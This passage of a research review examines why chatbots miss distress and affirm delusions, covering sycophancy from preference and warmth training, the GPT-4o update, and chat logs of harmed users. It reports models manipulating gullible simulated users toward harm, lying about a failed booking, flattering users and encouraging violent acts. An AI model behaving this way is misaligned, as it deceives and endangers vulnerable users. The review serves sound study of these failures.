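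The 3% figures overstate how often the models detected nothing, though. GPT-5.5 took at least a gentle step in 71% of the scattered conversations, so it usually detected something wrong but did less than the support workers wanted. Failing to acknowledge any distress is a clearer sign of missed danger. Grok 4.3 did this in 57% of scattered conversations, against 1% when the remarks came together, and Llama 4 Maverick did it in 22% and 5%.

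Even a gentle step may be a response to the last remark alone. If a user apologises for being slow because they aren't sleeping, a model might offer a tip about sleep even if it had inferred nothing from the previous four remarks. The researchers could have measured how much the earlier remarks contributed by testing a conversation with only the last one, but they didn't. They also scored only the reply to message 21, so a model that had recommended a doctor at message 11 and didn't repeat the advice would have counted as failing.

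Peart and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap between developers. Anthropic's published guidelines ask Claude to volunteer information that a user would want and to protect the user's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells models never to override what the user or developer has asked for. A model following that rule might respond to a user's struggles when they are the main subject of a message but pass over them when the user mentions them in passing while making a practical request. The researchers say their data cannot show whether the guidelines cause the difference. If they do, part of this result supports the explanation that developers told the chatbot how to behave.

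Professionals whose job is to protect people also fail to put scattered warning signs together. Peart and colleagues cite a British government analysis of domestic homicides that found six cases in which practitioners said they might have judged the risk differently had they considered earlier assessments together. In some of these cases, the police had assessed each incident separately. Practitioners can make such mistakes even when they care about the victim.

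A model could fail in this study without endorsing a delusion. In the combined psychosis messages, the user even says that they know how it all sounds. The result therefore bears on affirmation indirectly. A model that misses these signs in a user who is convinced that their pills are poisoned has one less reason not to agree.

### Some disclosures register more than others

Recognition also varies with what the user discloses. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) had 43 American therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an openly published model that is now old. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message, in an order that varied between clients. The participants worded the disclosures themselves, then marked whether each reply named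 the danger, showed empathy, pointed to help or invited the client to keep talking.

The model named the risk an estimated 85% of the time (68% to 94%) when a client's first message disclosed past self-injury without any wish to die, but 27% of the time (16% to 43%) when the message disclosed past thoughts of suicide. The margins are wide but don't overlap. Nearly every reply expressed empathy, whatever the client had disclosed, so a reader could not tell from a reply's warmth whether it would name the risk.

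The model may have recognised suicidal thoughts as dangerous even when it didn't say so. It often acted on a danger it hadn't named, and the odds of it offering a specific resource, such as a crisis line, were about 27 times higher for past suicidal thoughts than for hopelessness. The therapists were judging what the replies said, which is an imperfect guide to what the model had picked up.

The model also became more likely to name risk as the disclosures mounted, with the odds rising by about 62% every two turns. Roughly the opposite happened when the remarks were scattered. These clients talked only about their troubles, whereas the young person in the other script kept asking about captions and pasta. The unrelated requests may therefore hide the signs more than the number of messages does, although the two studies used different models and measures. Even as its recognition improved,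 the model became less likely to invite clients to keep talking, and clinical guidance treats that kind of withdrawal as a fault.

In *MHDash*, Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026) asked models directly how much danger a person was in. They used GPT-4o to turn 1,000 social media posts into ten-round conversations and tested six models on 150 of them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3. All six are now old. Both Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini caught every conversation that experts had labelled severe, while DeepSeek-V3 missed 12.5% of these and GPT-3.5 missed 25%. The models missed between 43.5% and 78.3% of the moderate-risk conversations. They also missed half of the conversations about suicide attempts and at least 55.6% of those about suicidal behaviour.

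These rates look alarming partly because they count any wrong label as a miss. A model would miss a moderate case by rating it severe, or an attempt by labelling it as suicidal thoughts. The test set also contained only a handful of attempts and severe cases. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o ranked the conversations by severity fairly well, with rank correlations of about 0.6, even though they often chose the wrong category. This is consistent with a model that can judge relative severity but misplaces the boundaries between categories.

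### Taking a sincere user for a role-player

People ask chatbots to write thrillers and screenplays and to role-play, and a good assistant plays along. If the user in the invented exchange were drafting a novel about a poisoner, it would be sensible to ask how the character will manage meals. A model that mistakes a real person's delusion for fiction can therefore endorse it with a reply that would have helped a novelist.

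The right response can change partway through a conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who came to believe, through discussions of science fiction, that they were a character with supernatural powers. Another had a chatbot play a recurring character from their screenplay and developed romantic feelings for it. A third asked the chatbot to play a prophet and help write mystical texts, and eventually identified it as one of the beings in those texts. A model would have been right to treat these conversations as fiction at first but wrong to continue, and no single message marks the point where it should have stopped. Even a conversation that didn't begin as fiction can come to resemble it, as *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) argues about Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT cast as a lonely hero with a brilliant helper.

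Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, found a model treating a user's real-life plan as role-play or creative writing. They replayed conversations from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, and had newer models write the next reply. Qwen3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, made this mistake in a reasoning trace, the working that some models write before they answer. This is a single example, and a trace may not reflect what determined the reply, but it is more direct evidence of misreading than a bad answer alone.

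When Moore and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort, delusion-related behaviour fell by 2.6 percentage points, a change they couldn't distinguish from zero. If models misread users only because they answer too quickly, more reasoning would probably have helped more. Once a model has misread a user, further reasoning may build on the mistake.

Training that rewards agreement could also lead a model to read a delusion as fiction, because that reading lets it carry on agreeing. A model that is simply poor at judging sincerity should sometimes make the opposite mistake, treating a novelist's plot as a real crisis and suggesting a helpline. If nearly all its mistakes let the conversation continue pleasantly, poor judgement is a less convincing explanation.

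### Losing the thread

Models also get worse at tasks that have nothing to do with mental health when the information arrives bit by bit. Laban and colleagues took complete instructions and revealed them over several messages. Performance fell by 39% on average across six kinds of task, according to *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026). For this comparison to be fair, the single prompt and the conversation have to contain the same information. *Found in Conversation* (2026) states the condition as

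*I*(*q*) = *I*(*u*₁) ∪ *I*(*u*₂) ∪ … ∪ *I*(*u*ₙ)

where *q* is the single prompt, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the user's messages, and *I* stands for the information each contains. When the two sides match, any gap in performance comes from how the information arrived. The study of scattered remarks follows the same logic.

Laban and colleagues mainly blamed premature assumptions. Models filled in missing details and attempted an answer before the user had finished. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that deleting the model's earlier replies from the conversation partly restored its performance on maths problems. In some cases, a detail the model had made up in one turn carried through several more and led to a wrong answer. Something similar could happen in the invented exchange if the model assumed in an early, sympathetic reply that the family was hostile.

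The maths results involve no vulnerable users and nobody who wants a wrong answer, so neither indifference to the user nor a tendency to flatter explains why a model loses track of a sum. If long conversations worsen performance even in maths, they probably contribute to failures with troubled users too.

Real medical conversations show a similar decline. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from patients' own questions and follow-ups, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 two turns later. Claude Haiku lost 25 points over the same turns. Both are older models, and follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones, so this comparison is harder to interpret than the maths results.

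Moore and colleagues studied the effect of conversation length in the delusional conversations themselves. When they included 350 earlier messages before a conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Copying bad replies from the longer history doesn't explain all of the effect, because each extra 100 messages was still associated with about 4 percentage points more delusion-related behaviour when the researchers held the amount of earlier chatbot misbehaviour constant. The rest could come from the model losing track of the conversation or from a gradual drift in its persona.

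Training can remove some of this weakness. *Found in Conversation* reports that a method in which models teach themselves closed 75% to 100% of the gap on maths and left their single-prompt performance largely intact. The models already had the mathematical ability but had to learn to use it in a conversation.

### Kind phrases from a template

A reply can also sound attentive because the model has learned what attentive replies look like. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) divides supportive messages into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing, giving advice and asking a question. It compares human replies to Reddit posts with replies from six old models: GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 in one study, and GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 in another.

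Most of the models' replies followed one template. They sometimes opened with sympathy, then paraphrased the post and validated the feelings in it, sometimes added encouragement, and moved on to advice and information, with the later stages repeating. In the first study, this template matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones. Because the researchers had built the template on those replies, they also tried it on the second set, where it matched 60% to 83% of the models' replies and 6% of the human ones. Readers in the first study rated the models' replies as more empathic than the human ones.

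The invented reply starts similarly, and its sympathy and praise would suit someone who had just left a bad job. The paraphrasing step is especially misleading because repeating a fact makes a model appear to understand what it means.

The models also seldom asked questions, with between 1% and 11% of their replies in the first study containing one. A model that rarely asks will tend to act on its first guess about who is writing and why. The setting exaggerates how rarely the models ask, because each wrote a single reply to a single post, with a limit of 150 words.

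However, Gueorguieva and colleagues call their work descriptive and do not judge the template. A reply can follow the template and still include a warning in its advice. One reply that they reproduce, to someone who hurt themselves while enraged at a video game, follows the sequence closely but also calls the behaviour concerning and suggests a therapist. A researcher could test whether models apply the template regardless of danger by writing pairs of posts that express the same feeling but differ in one fact, such as whether the writer has left a job or stopped an antipsychotic, and checking whether the validation changes.

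### Answering when asked and noticing unprompted

The obvious objection is that these models are competent. They can describe delusions accurately and say how to respond to them, and the best of them solve mathematical and programming problems that most people can't. It would be odd if they couldn't notice that a user had stopped taking their medication.

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2025) provides some data to support this objection. Three models sorted 206 messages into six kinds of mental health crisis or none. GPT-4o-mini's labels agreed with those of four human experts at an average kappa of 0.645, while the experts agreed with one another at only 0.553. Yet when five models replied to a larger set of messages, GPT-4o-mini's replies had the lowest average score, 4.55 out of 5, and averaged 3.67 for messages about suicidal thoughts. A score of 3 means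 that a reply shows some care but leaves out key safety steps. GPT-4o-mini also did the scoring, so it could identify shortcomings in its own replies. Each message was presented separately, so there was no long conversation to lose track of. The other four models that replied were GPT-5-nano, Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 Fast, and all five are now old.

The reply to this objection is that classifying on request is easier than noticing unprompted. The classification instructions mentioned that a crisis might be present, defined each kind and included examples. When the model had to answer the user, it received only the message. A proofreader who knows that a sentence contains a mistake will usually find it, but may miss it when reading for the plot. Hard maths problems don't test unprompted noticing either, because they state what the model should work on.

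Several results fit this distinction. The downloadable models in Aquilina and colleagues' study steered users towards help more often after assessing them. Peart and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues in which three assistants intervened appropriately 87.5% of the time when a user's messages were combined in one prompt, and 50% of the time when the same messages came as a conversation. The combined prompt also told the assistants to consider everything the user had said, so the difference may not be due to format alone, but a real conversation lacks that kind of cue. Outside mental health, *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that several models could request the facts missing from an arithmetic problem in a single turn but became less reliable when they had to obtain them through an exchange.

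The distinction partly answers the objection, but it doesn't explain why models differ. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 were both paid products from leading developers in the summer of 2026, yet one met the support workers' standard in 3% of scattered conversations and the other in 87%. A gap in general ability is unlikely to explain this difference. More plausibly, one developer had trained its model to watch for such remarks, or to act on them, and the other hadn't. The missing competence would then be a specific habit of attention that training can supply. A critic could also say that a system that can spot danger but doesn't look for it lacks concern.

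### Evidence that would separate ability from willingness

A researcher could easily use the script about Sarah and the weekend to make the comparison suggested earlier, between hints of danger and equally faint hints of other kinds. The five worrying remarks could be replaced with five harmless hints that also have to be put together, for example that the user can't eat gluten. A model that worked out the diet but missed the psychosis would have either a specific difficulty recognizing distress or too little regard for it. The existing script already provides some evidence. At message 21, the user asks for a plan "based on that", meaning the budget from the previous few messages, and the researchers found that the conversations they checked stayed coherent. The models were apparently keeping track of the practical details, though the budget was much more recent than the first signs of distress.

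Peart and colleagues propose changing the instructions instead. A researcher could run the conversations with scattered remarks about wellbeing under two system prompts, one telling the model to attend to the user's wellbeing without being asked and the other telling it to help only with the request. If the first prompt restores a strong response, the model already had the ability but needed a reason to use it. They also suggest having the model keep a running summary of anything the user mentions about their wellbeing. If the summary helps and the first prompt does not, the model's difficulty was in connecting the remarks. Researchers have begun to run a more direct test, in which they ask a model what it has noticed during the same conversation where it fails.

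Any such test has to count false alarms as well as catches. In the inequality, a model acts once *p* rises above *a*/(*wH*). Recognition determines how well *p* separates users in danger from users who are fine, while concern and the pressure to agree set the threshold. Psychologists who study perception have a standard measure of the separation:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. Suppose one model raises a concern with 60% of users in danger and 5% of users who are fine, and another does so with 90% and 30%. Their *d*′ values are about 1.9 and 1.8, so they distinguish the two groups about equally well. The second model raises a concern with more of the users in danger because it has a lower threshold for raising one, not because it is better at recognising risk.

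Most of the results above are catch rates, and a higher catch rate alone doesn't show whether a model recognizes problems better or just has a lower threshold for raising concern. Peart and colleagues tested conversations with no worrying remarks, but none with mildly worrying remarks that don't indicate a problem, such as a mention of one late night. They recommend adding these, because a model that had only lowered its threshold would start interrupting people who are fine.

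## The case that chatbots are trained and told to agree

A model can recognise a danger and still praise the user. In the inequality above, the system gives the protective reply when *w* × *p* × *H* > *a*. Because *p* can't exceed 1, a system whose tendency to agree, *a*, is larger than *w* × *H* will agree even when it is certain the user is in danger. People who blame training and instructions think developers made *a* this large, mostly by accident, by rewarding replies that people liked and telling their chatbots to be warm. Researchers can strengthen or weaken this tendency, so much of the evidence comes from controlled experiments.

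### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

In preference training, a rater reads a user's message and two possible replies, then picks the better one. Suppose many raters compare two replies to the message about the poisoned pills, and 60% pick the one that affirms the belief over the one that protects the user.

The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score. A common way to connect scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

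*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*₁ − *r*₀)))

Here *P* is the probability that a rater prefers the affirming reply, *r*₁ is that reply's score, and *r*₀ is the score of the protective reply. Equal scores predict an even split. Solving for the gap between the scores gives

*r*₁ − *r*₀ = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that score highly. A chatbot that pursued the score alone could end up writing odd text that happens to suit the reward model, so the developer also penalises it for moving away from the original model. Training maximises

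average of *r*(*y*) − *λ* × average of ln(*π*(*y*) / *π*₀(*y*))

over the replies *y* that the chatbot writes. The original model would write *y* with probability *π*₀(*y*), the trained model writes it with probability *π*(*y*), and *λ* is the weight of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if training has changed nothing.

The chatbot that does best on this measure gives each reply the probability

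*π*(*y*) = *π*₀(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) / *λ*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels out when one reply is compared with the other:

odds after training = odds before training × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *λ*)

Suppose the original model was equally likely to affirm the belief or protect the user. With a penalty weight of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of affirming by exp(10 × ln 1.5), which is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. At odds of 58 to 1, the trained chatbot affirms the belief about 98% of the time.

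A penalty weight of 1 would have reproduced the raters' 60–40 split. With a lighter penalty, the chatbot does better by giving the slightly preferred reply nearly every time. The result also depends on how often the original model affirmed the belief. If it did so only once in 100 replies, the same training would raise that to about 37 in 100.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses these standard formulas to work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the most common form of preference training.) It shows that the effect can depend on how hard the developer trains. Suppose the original model has ten equally likely ways of affirming the belief. Raters prefer nine of them to the protective reply by 60 to 40, but reject the tenth, which is crude, by 99 to 1. The affirming replies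 then score slightly worse on average than the protective one, so very light training makes affirmation rarer. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, training nearly eliminates the crude reply and makes the other nine much more common, leaving affirmation about 52 times as common as protection. Training on the preferences of raters who firmly reject blatant flattery could therefore still produce a chatbot that flatters subtly.

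The 58 to 1 figure shows that a chatbot can develop a strong habit of agreeing even if raters don't strongly like agreement. It can't be used to predict how any product will behave, because the calculation assumes perfect training and unlimited data. Real developers also combine many rewards, and a reward model has to learn one way of scoring every kind of message.

### How much raters prefer agreement

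Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, larger samples led to more agreement on those questions and less on the others, which were the majority.

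People's choices also seem to show only a weak preference for agreeable replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how agreeable replies were in three public datasets where people had compared them. The preferred reply was often no more agreeable than the rejected one. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, it was more agreeable in 35.5% of cases and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right.

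Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple account in which raters teach models to flatter. They do, but the mathematical argument works even if raters only slightly prefer agreement. When one reply was more agreeable than the other, it won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, very close to the 60% in the worked example. The replies differed in other ways too, so agreement may not be why those replies won.

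A reward model could also learn to favor agreement when raters choose sensibly. If users in the training data are usually right, raters will usually have good reason to reward agreement, and the model may learn to reward it even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, although they didn't train a model on the data to test it.

Who rates the replies probably matters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote a message also rates the replies, because that person may share the mistake in it. The newsletter Interconnects makes the same point. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the preference for agreement reached 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users rate replies to their own messages, but was −2.3 points in Community Alignment. This contrast fits the conjecture, though the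 datasets also differ in other respects. Someone who believes that their family is poisoning them is a poor judge of a reply about poisoning, but can still rate it with a thumbs-up button.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then used the instructions for 20 values to train copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and trained other copies with instructions favouring each value's opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time and the second group 36.9%.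 The first group agreed more for all 20 values, and the gap grew throughout training. But the gap was still small, and the researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to favour agreement. Randomly chosen values had mixed effects.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025 is the best-documented case of a company accidentally strengthening this pressure in a product. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. It first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model's replies "overly supportive but disingenuous".

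OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May. The update combined several changes, including better use of stored memories, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone. Developers add rewards together with different weights, so a new reward reduces the influence of the existing ones even if nobody changes them. The thumbs-up reward could have weakened the main reward in this way. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

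OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. The update did well on the automated tests used to approve releases, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI let this outweigh the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. Users' approval therefore affected the model twice, first as a training reward and then as a reason to release it. A company that chooses between versions by how much users like them is selecting for agreement, even without the thumbs-up reward.

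The instructions seemed a likely cause at the time. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, compared ChatGPT's system prompt before and after the first fix. The old version included the line quoted earlier about matching the user's vibe. The new version replaced it with instructions to "Engage warmly yet honestly with the user" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

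Willison later added that OpenAI had confirmed the line about the user's vibe was not the cause. Other observers reported that the line had been in the prompt for much longer. An unchanged instruction can't explain a sudden change in behaviour by itself, though it may have made the retrained model worse. The main cause was therefore probably training. But OpenAI says the new prompt quickly reduced much of the harm, so instructions could partly counteract the effects of training.

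Missing competence explains this episode poorly. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o lost its knowledge of mental illness in the update and regained it when OpenAI restored the previous version. However, OpenAI had trained the previous version on preferences too, so withdrawing the update removed only the extra pressure to agree. The episode therefore can't show how GPT-4o would have treated deluded users with no reward for agreement.

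### Training on users' approval

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had published an experiment on this kind of training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users told a chatbot therapist about harmful things they wanted to do, such as misusing drugs or committing violence. The model had already had safety training, and at first it gave almost entirely appropriate advice. When the simulated users rewarded encouragement, it learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

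Real users wouldn't all reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues also divided their simulated users into two groups. One group was easy to influence. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved of harmful encouragement. The other users' descriptions suggested independence, and they approved of sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while treating the rest well. This still happened when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible.

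A company could easily miss such a model, because its average conversation would look fine and it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples during training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training helped more. But in another setting, where a booking tool kept failing, filtering stopped the model from lying about having made the booking, and the model learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

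The targeting is hard to explain as a failure to recognise vulnerability. The model had to distinguish easily influenced users from others, and it encouraged users based on that difference. This resembles the sign of missing concern proposed earlier, in which a system detects subtle facts about a user but uses them for purposes other than safety.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes by misdescribing what the user had said. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who build arguments for what they already want to do. The finding supports the suggestion that rewarding agreement can itself make a model misread a situation. However, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its reply. A reader who saw only the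 reasoning could mistake the model for a well-meaning adviser with poor judgement.

The experiment shows what this training can do, not what companies have done. A language model played the users, and the researchers set up some of those users to reward harm. User feedback was the only reward in the main experiments, whereas OpenAI's thumbs-up signal was one of many. The trained model is also very old now, although larger models from the same period, up to Gemma-2 27B, learned similar behaviour.

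### Training for warmth

Agreement can also increase when nobody rewards it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, without using preference ratings. The models, all now old, were two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

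The researchers tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user both suggested a wrong answer and expressed an emotion, the difference was 12.1 points. Sadness had a particularly strong effect, with a difference of 11.9 points on questions where the user said they were sad.

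Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Most of the warm models had evidently kept their abilities but used them differently when talking to a user.

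Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that human writing may often sacrifice honesty for warmth, since people soften hard truths for someone who is struggling. A model that learns to write warmly may then also learn to soften the truth. In the invented exchange, the chatbot would respond warmly to the user's fear and could end up agreeing with the user as a result. This would explain why a chatbot fails to separate emotional validation from belief validation even though no developer wants it to endorse a delusion.

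The wrong beliefs in this study were mostly about facts with clear answers, such as the shape of the Earth. Delusions are a harder case because the chatbot often can't check them. Ibrahim and colleagues report early evidence that warm models also wrongly affirm users more often when giving personal advice. They don't claim that every way of making a model warm would have this effect.

### Instructions to be agreeable

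System prompts allow a cleaner comparison because the model's weights stay the same. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the original models the warmth instructions as a system prompt instead of training them. Accuracy still fell, but the drop was smaller and varied more between models and tasks. The largest drops came when users suggested wrong answers, with Qwen-32b losing 14 points and the larger Llama model losing 12. Telling a model to be warm can therefore make it less accurate, but training does so more reliably.

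*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how users evaluate sycophantic assistants, compares an assistant that has no special prompt with three others. One is told to be accurate and use independent judgement, another to be supportive and validating, and the third to agree even at the expense of the facts. Running the invented exchange under these prompts would help to separate the effects of instructions from those of training. If the assistant with no special prompt behaved like the supportive one, its agreement would have to come from training or from the conversation itself.

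A developer can also increase agreement without asking for it. Many assistants put stored notes about the user before the conversation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user, followed by a message in which that user made a claim. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models weren't simply reacting to a longer prompt. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

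None of these comparisons used the actual instructions of a companion service such as Replika or Character.AI, which sell friendship and romance. Companion chatbots may be instructed to be much closer to users than general assistants are, and people may use them for months, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

### Agreeing one message at a time

In the worst reported cases, users became more and more certain over weeks of conversation. Steady agreement from a chatbot can be enough to cause this, even if the chatbot isn't steering the user toward a belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a user who is unsure which of two claims is true. In each round, the user states their current opinion and the chatbot answers with a piece of evidence. The user then updates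 their belief by the rules of probability, without bias or error.

A sycophantic chatbot in this model picks the evidence, real or invented, that best supports the opinion the user has just stated, without aiming to persuade them of either claim. If the user leans towards the false claim early on, the chatbot's support makes them more likely to state it again, and the chatbot then supports it again. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted the users who became at least 99% sure of the false claim. Almost none did with an impartial chatbot, while half did with a chatbot that was always sycophantic. The rate was significantly above the impartial baseline even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

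The researchers then restricted the chatbot to true facts. Fewer simulated users became deluded, but some still did, because the chatbot could choose which facts to mention. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped but did not solve the problem. The simulated users begin undecided and treat the chatbot as their only source of evidence, so the exact rates are weak evidence about real people.

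The result weakens the argument that ChatGPT's escalation shows a lack of concern. A chatbot with a fixed tendency to agree would also come to endorse stranger claims, because the user would be making them. But the simulation explains how the spiral happens, not why the chatbot doesn't leave it.

### A rival to missing concern, or its origin

OpenAI describes sycophancy as a side effect of trying to be useful and supportive. On this view, the model can protect users, but something pushes it to agree, and developers can remove that pressure. There is good evidence that the ability is intact. Most of the warm models kept their knowledge, and GPT-4o behaved better within a day or so of getting new instructions.

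Critics can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion, that a system which puts approval ahead of the user's safety whenever the two conflict lacks functional concern, whatever the cause. On this reading, preference training explains why that concern is missing.

The critics' reading fits training better than it fits instructions. A system prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it makes sense to say that the model would have done better without it. Training changes the weights, and with them the model's dispositions. Afterward, there is no separate, more caring model underneath that the reward is suppressing. The small model that learned to target gullible users had behaved well until a few rounds of training changed it, so whatever protective disposition it had was not very stable.

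Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results also roughly test how much weight models give to the user's interests. Under the inequality, extra pressure to agree should matter less when more is at stake, because *w* × *H* is larger. Yet a user profile raised inappropriate agreement by almost the same amount for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94 points). This slightly supports the critics, but some models showed a larger increase for high-stakes claims and others for medium-stakes ones, and a model that failed to detect the stakes would show the same pattern.

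The critics' position also has a weakness, because if being shaped by approval ruled out concern, no amount of good behaviour could show that a trained model had it. If 60% of raters had preferred the protective reply, the same training would have produced a chatbot that protected the user 58 times for every time it affirmed the belief. If that chatbot kept protecting users who disliked it for doing so, it would have functional concern by the definition used here, even though it had learned this from ratings.

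Removing the pressure to agree would not be enough to produce such a chatbot. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty for agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic than it was originally. In the worked example, a penalty of ln 1.5 cancels the raters' preference, so the chatbot still affirms the belief half the time, as it did before that training. That tendency comes from pretraining on human text, before anyone had rewarded the model for agreeing. To lower the rate, a developer would have to reward the model for protecting the user, even when the user would rather hear agreement.

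## What chat logs and court cases can and cannot show

Most of the evidence so far comes from scripted messages, simulated users or test questions. Logs of real conversations show what chatbots told people who were in trouble. These logs are harder to interpret because nobody varied one factor at a time, and because they come mainly from users who say a chatbot harmed them and from families who are suing.

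### Nineteen users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyses 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from a chatbot. Some had answered a survey advertised between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people with such experiences. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

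The team read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message against these codes, with the three previous messages as context. When the researchers checked 560 messages, its scores matched the human majority 77.9% of the time (a kappa of 0.566, compared with 0.613 among the humans). Agreement varied a lot between codes, and was barely better than chance for chatbots misrepresenting their own abilities.

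Nine users had developed pseudoscientific theories, on subjects such as faster-than-light travel, and nine had discussed whether AI is sentient. Gemini found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages, and claims or hints of sentience in 21.2% of chatbots' messages. It also found sycophancy in most chatbot messages, though the study gives the share as more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another.

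The sycophancy figure is weaker evidence against the chatbots than it looks. It includes replies that merely restate what the user said. These made up 36.3% of chatbot messages, and a good listener might also give them. The researchers had no logs from unharmed users for comparison, and they warn that many of their codes would also fit ordinary conversations. The 37.5% of messages in which chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas are harder to excuse.

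The replies to suicidal and violent thoughts say more about why chatbots fail:

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) | After violent thoughts (82 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act or, for self-harm, pointed to help | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated the act | 9.9% | 33.3% |

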